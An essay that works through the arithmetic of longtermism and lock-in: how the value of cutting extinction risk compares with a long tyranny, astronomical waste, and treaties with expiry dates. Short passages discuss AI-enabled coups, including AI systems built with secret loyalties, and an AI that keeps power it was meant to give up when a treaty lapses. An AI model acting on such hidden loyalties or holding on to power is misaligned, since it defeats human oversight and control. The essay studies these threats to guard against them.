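| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
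| Constant value, with risk cut in every century | 0.56 | 56 |

Growth helps, but much less when the risk is high, because few civilisations survive long enough to benefit from it. Even cutting the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent in every future century would be worth only 45 centuries.

How long a safety measure lasts also matters less than one might expect. Muñoz Morán extends this kind of model to measures of different durations, such as a law on AI computing power that the next government repeals after five years, or an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. If the risk is otherwise 20 percent per century, halving it for five years is worth about 2.5 years of human life, halving it for 2,000 years about 400, and halving it forever about 450.

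The same cap applies to a lock-in that human extinction would end. If the risk of extinction were a constant 20 percent per century, a harmful constitution that ended after 1,000 years would do 89 percent as much expected harm as one built to last forever.

Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction could have enormous value if we live in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth 16 centuries of human survival. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not survive the other 19.

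Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by uniting. India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so unity would give each of them less than seven times as many people to care about, which is far less than the factor by which the argument needs risk to fall. Another reason comes from an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety and less on consumption. Thorstad objects that the risks people fear most, such as engineered pandemics, come from technology more than from consumption, and that new safety technology can itself be dangerous. For instance, technology that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it.

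A footnote sets aside the argument that matters most for claims about lock-in, which is that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, could still be reducing risk millions of years from now. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AGI-run institution could last that long. If they are right, a lock-in could remove the limit that these risks place on its own importance. A world government that cut the risk from 20 percent per century to one in a million would lengthen humanity's expected future from four centuries to about a million centuries. That would be very good or terrible, depending on whether the government's constitution was decent or cruel.

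*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the cap holds only for someone almost certain that risk will never fall close to zero. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk drops to one in a million per century after this century, and a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 200 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. If that is right, the case for caring about the far future doesn't have to depend on tiny probabilities.

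The same reply questions the usual figures for extinction risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be right, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 years at Stern's rate.

These replies don't refute the mathematics of the cap, but they show that the cap depends on confidence about risks in the distant future, which is hard to justify. However, they also make the case for preventing extinction depend heavily on the chance of lasting safety. Anyone who puts that chance at 1 percent should be able to explain why it is not one in a million, since the difference changes the value of preventing extinction roughly a thousandfold.

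### When the end date matters

In the first example of a lock-in with low contingency, both versions ended on the same date. Suppose instead that each lasts exactly a million years from its founding. The one founded in 2050 would then end 10,000 years before the one that would have arisen without it. If every year under either lock-in is equally bad, the founders have made a million years of harm start 10,000 years earlier without adding to the total.

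In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives a general account of why the stakes grow with the horizon. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and treats the area under it as the total value of the future, which equals the average value per year multiplied by the length of the future. Events today can change the curve in four simple ways. An advancement brings everything forward by a fixed time, and a speed-up makes everything happen faster from now on. A gain adds the same amount to every future year, and an enhancement raises every year's value by the same percentage.

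The effect of the first two depends on what ends civilisation. An outside cause, such as the Sun, would end it on the same date however fast people progress. But if a dangerous technology ends it, reaching every stage of progress sooner also brings the end sooner.

Suppose the world now produces 1 unit of value a year, will average 80 over the next million years, and will produce 100 a year at the end.

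| Change | Benefit if the end date is fixed | Benefit if the end date moves with progress | Effect of a future 1,000 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything happens 10 years earlier | 990 | −10 | None |
| Everything happens 1% faster | about 200,000 | about −790,000 | 1,000 times as large |
| 1 extra unit every year | 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 times as large |
| Every year 1% better | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1,000 times as large |

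With a fixed end date, bringing progress forward by ten years replaces ten years at today's low value with ten at the high final value. If the end also comes ten years earlier, humanity loses ten years. In both cases, the size of the gain or loss doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, even though the change affects all of it. Real progress is rarely so uniform, though, and people might do better by advancing safety faster than danger.

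A lock-in could produce any of these changes. If a treaty creates a good world order in 2050 that would otherwise have emerged in 2060, it is an advancement, and its value does not grow with the horizon. If the treaty permanently establishes better values than the world would otherwise have had, it is closer to an enhancement, and its value grows in proportion to the future's length. Ord thinks many apparent enhancements are not permanent gains, because somebody else would have made the same improvement later. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Lock-in is one of the few ways an improvement could be a permanent gain, since it can prevent anyone from making the same improvement later.

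Preventing extinction is more likely to have a lasting effect, because extinction is irreversible. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent increases the expected value of the future by 1.25 percent, the same as making every future year 1.25 percent better. An effort to lock in better values would have to improve the whole future by at least 1.25 percent to match that.

As the future gets longer, an advancement becomes less valuable relative to an increase in humanity's chance of reaching that future. Ord calculates that if humanity will spend most of its time near its final level of value, bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of reaching a million-year future. For a trillion-year future, the equivalent increase is one in a trillion.

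## When a very long lock-in counts as temporary

A tyranny that lasted a million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, might not count as an existential catastrophe if it then fell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop well. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that Ord also requires the loss of potential to be permanent. The tyranny would take up 0.2 percent of civilisation's future if civilisation lasts for the 500 million years that Earth may stay habitable, and one part in 100 million if it lasts until the stars burn out, in about 10¹⁴ years.

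### Whether a catastrophe has to be permanent

Ord does not apply the condition strictly. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he includes cases with a remote chance of recovery and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Greaves shows why some leeway is necessary. A global dictatorship might have a 99 percent chance of lasting until humanity dies out. If "potential" means the best future still possible, that dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because people might still escape.

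Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and considers both 50 and 90 percent reasonable cut-offs. Under this definition, whether a takeover counts depends on the evidence available when it happens. Suppose that years under the regime are worth nothing and that civilisation will last 500 million years. If everyone knows that the regime will fall after a million years, the loss is 0.2 percent. If the regime is equally likely to last a million years or the whole 500 million, the expected loss is 50.1 percent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the lower cut-off, even if the regime later falls.

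Greaves also describes a sadist who creates so many tortured people this century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The sadist then dies, and life returns to normal. This could reduce the expected value of the future as much as extinction would, without any permanent change. Greaves suggests that one might still require permanence in order to focus on realistic cases, nearly all of which involve lasting losses. That is a sensible reason to restrict a definition, but leaving temporary catastrophes out of it doesn't make them less bad.

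The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* goes further and calls permanence a superfluous concept. It points out that Ord expects every dystopia to end eventually and worries about the state it leaves humanity in. That state could matter more than the dystopia itself. If the fall of a million-year tyranny left humanity 10 percentage points less likely to survive the next 499 million years, the expected loss would be about 50 million years, or 50 times the length of the tyranny.

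### The price of a million-year delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If civilisation instead used the stars' energy to run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

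Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put safety far ahead of speed, although this argument may seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a small part of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. With a billion years available, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time.

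By the same reasoning, a million-year lock-in that merely held civilisation back would be about as bad as a 0.1-percentage-point increase in existential risk. If each year of the lock-in were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the lock-in would be about twice as bad.

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is carrying them away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year a year, measured against the background of galaxies. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. This is consistent with Ord's rounded figure of one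 part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year.

A million-year delay would therefore lose about three million galaxies, but only 0.02 percent of the total. A delay of about 50 million years would lose 1 percent, and a delay of about a billion years would lose 20 percent. These percentages are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the percentage lost is what matters. On that view, a million-year delay would be worth accepting if it raised humanity's chance of eventually settling space by more than one part in 5,000.

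For a civilisation that will last 10¹⁴ years, this loss of galaxies is about 20,000 times as important as the lost time. These figures assume that the density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it changes, the limits could be very different.

A regime is temporary in this sense only if it ends everywhere. In a million years, its ships could settle the whole Milky Way, and a revolution on Earth would not end its rule around other stars. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have isolated each group of galaxies, and no outsider could ever overthrow a regime that controlled an entire group.

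### Objections to ranking it low

People living under the regime would get little comfort from its being temporary. If it ruled 10 billion people at a time, each with an 80-year life, it would have 125 trillion subjects over a million years, about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. Yet on Bostrom's lower estimate, delaying the settlement of the supercluster by 12 seconds would prevent about as many people from ever living.

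Longtermists can reply that they give each of those 125 trillion people full weight, unlike governments that discount the future. They also count the million years of delay, so they have more reason than most people to prevent the regime. They rank it below extinction only when resources are too limited to prevent both.

But some choices would require trading one for the other. Suppose the coalition of 2050 offered to cut existential risk by one percentage point in return for a million years of tyranny. By Bostrom's calculation, humanity should accept, since the cut is worth ten million years of delay. Someone who believes in rights can object that nobody may enslave trillions of people to improve the odds for others. Bostrom allows that people whose ethical views include non-utilitarian elements might not accept his conclusion. A longtermist could accept rights as a limit on what people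 may do and still use expected value to decide which threats to work on first. That seems the better position, but it means the states cannot decide whether to accept the coalition's offer by arithmetic alone.

Views that give priority to preventing suffering also change the calculation. If a year under the regime is 500 times as bad as an ordinary year is good, a million years of it would cancel out 500 million good years. The regime's share of history would then be a poor measure of its importance. Longtermists can answer that such views also give reasons to care about the far future, which might contain even more suffering. But these views would favour preventing cruel regimes over preventing extinction, and Greaves notes that they may not count extinction as bad at all.

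The most practical objection is that nobody could be sure the regime would end. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent but tells nobody outside its inner circle, so people reasonably keep hoping to overthrow it. The table shows how even a small chance of permanence changes the expected loss from a regime that would otherwise last a million years, assuming that years under it are worth nothing.

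| Length of civilisation's future | Share lost if the regime certainly ends | Expected share lost with a 1% chance that it never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million years | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion years | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10¹⁴ years | 0.000001% | 1% |

For the longest future, a 1 percent chance of permanence makes the expected loss a million times larger. Longtermists can therefore accept this objection and give the regime a high priority by their own standards. For the same reason, calling a lock-in "temporary" should lower its priority only if there is very strong evidence that it will end.

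### What is at stake within one lifetime

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to prevent lock-in. Bostrom considers a similar view of extinction, that it is bad because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each current life. He puts that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, very important but not overwhelmingly so.

Suppose a global tyranny would take away half the value of the next 40 years for 8 billion people. That would equal a loss of 160 billion years of good life. Cutting the chance of such a tyranny by a tenth of a percentage point would save 160 million years in expectation. Valued at $1,000 each, far below what rich countries pay for a year of healthy life, those years would be worth $160 billion. Discounting at 3 percent a year would reduce the figure by about 40 percent.

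In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, without appealing to distant generations. They also think cost-benefit analysis is a better basis for democratic policy than longtermism, which could demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. Their argument is harder to apply to tyranny, because governments put a standard monetary value on preventing deaths but not on preserving political freedom.

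Over one lifetime, preventing a takeover matters much more than preventing it from becoming permanent. A regime with an ordinary 2 percent chance of falling each year would rule for about 28 of the next 40 years on average, so making it invulnerable would add only about 12.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about this earlier stage. It warns that a small group could seize power even in an established democracy by replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI, building secret loyalties into AI systems, or keeping the most capable systems to itself. The report recommends auditing AI for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the best systems, and buying AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. These measures would be worthwhile whether the regime installed by a coup lasted ten years or a billion.

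Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets no timescale for entrenched power either. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, however briefly they might hold it. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider how reversible the harm would be, including the chance of nearly permanent entrenchment.

### If people stopped ageing

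One lifetime might become very long. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen ask whether people alive today could have a selfish reason to care about the far future, which they take to begin in 100 years. They first consider a hypothetical treatment that stops ageing. In 2019, about 0.13 percent of Americans aged 30 died within a year. If a person's yearly risk of death stayed at that level forever, their life expectancy would be about 770 years (1/0.0013), and they would have a 27 percent chance of living for 1,000 years.

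Nobody knows whether such a treatment will work, so they calculate how likely it would have to be. If it works, a person can expect about 94 years of life in the next century and 676 afterwards. If it fails, they can expect 50 years, all within the century. With *q* as the chance of success, most of their expected life lies more than 100 years away when

676q > 94q + 50(1 − q).

This holds if *q* is above about 8 percent. Gustafsson and Kosonen call the resulting claim weak prudential longtermism. The treatment might still come too late for people who are already adults, since some researchers think it would have to begin at a very young age.

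A life this long would make a durable constitution matter much more to the people living under it. Someone with a 0.13 percent yearly risk of death would have a 94 percent chance of outliving an ordinary constitution with a 2 percent yearly hazard. If the constitution of 2050 had a yearly hazard of 1 in 10,000, the same person would have only a 7 percent chance of outliving it and could expect to spend about 714 years under it.

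The strong version of prudential longtermism requires at least 10,000 times as many expected years after the first century as during it. Stopping ageing could meet this requirement only if the yearly risk of death also fell to about one in a million, or lower still if the treatment might not work. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore turn to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer. They assume that what matters in survival is a continuous chain of memories and other mental connections, or an unbroken stream of consciousness.

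A single upload that lived forever might not be enough to support the strong version. If it gradually forgot its past, each later year would matter less to the original person, and the far future would dominate only if the upload kept 99.9999 percent of its psychology each year. But the total value could be enormous if an upload can be copied many times and the value of every copy's life counts towards the original person's interests. Gustafsson and Kosonen think even a small chance of this supports the strong version for some people alive today. Readers who doubt that a copy's happiness benefits the original have much less reason to agree.

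Long lives would not give people all the same priorities as other longtermists. Bostrom argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within our lifetimes below 1 percent. Someone who wants current people to benefit should therefore weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that their view supports accepting somewhat more existential risk if faster AI progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time. That trade-off looks worse once lock-in is included, because people who gained centuries of life might spend them under a ruler who had also stopped ageing.

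### Expiry dates and review clauses

Forethought thinks an AGI-enforced treaty could spare two countries the damage of war or economic conflict. An expiry date would keep the treaty from being permanent. If it lapsed after 50 years, most of its signers could not bind their grandchildren.

How well this works depends on how likely renewal is. The next table assumes that an arrangement lasts 50 years at a time and has the same chance of renewal at every review.

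| Chance of each renewal | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 years | 2 in a million | practically 0 |
| 90% | 500 years | 14% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 5,000 years | 83% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 500,000 years | 99.8% | 14% |

Periodic reviews that each have even a 1 percent chance of ending the arrangement protect very well against a million-year lock-in, but poorly against a thousand-year one. They don't help people who die before the first review. Anyone worried about lock-in over a single lifetime would need reviews every few years, each with a real chance of ending the arrangement.

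An arrangement that lapses unless people renew it is easier to end than one that continues unless they repeal it, especially if the people who benefit can block a vote. But an automatic lapse can also end a good arrangement, and a rival who knows the date can prepare to attack the day after.

People can also remove the expiry date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Many people welcomed that decision, but the founders of a tyranny could do the same. If leaders use each term to secure a longer one, as in lock-in escape velocity, the first review may be the only one at which opponents could end their rule. A government that designed its citizens to support it could even hold honest votes every year with no risk of losing.

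Having an AI enforce the expiry date would help only if the AI reliably gave up its own power. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it keeps its power and the arrangement lasts a million years. The expected duration of a 50-year treaty then rises to about 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the 1 percent chance of failure. Over long horizons, making the AI more likely to give up power therefore matters far more than shortening the treaty from 50 years to 30.

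An expiry date also cannot undo what happens before it. If a 50-year treaty let its signatories claim distant stars, ships launched in its first year at close to the speed of light would be almost 50 light-years away when it expired, and no ship launched after that could catch them.
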